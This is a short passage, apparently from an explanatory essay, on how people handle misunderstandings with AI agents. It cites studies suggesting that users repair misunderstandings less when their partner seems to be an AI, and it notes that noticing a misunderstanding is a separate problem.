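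One older finding suggests that a human-like manner could have the opposite effect, leading users to do more to help an agent understand them. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie reported in 2016 that people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) adds that people in that research worked hardest to establish common ground when the exchange most resembled a face-to-face conversation with another human.

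Few people would have expected the limited chatbots of 2016 to understand much, so users today may behave differently. Even if the finding still holds, it concerns what people do after they notice a misunderstanding, whereas people in the experiments with friends and spouses failed to notice one. Someone using a very human-like agent might patiently correct every mistake they notice and still never think to mention the backup folder.
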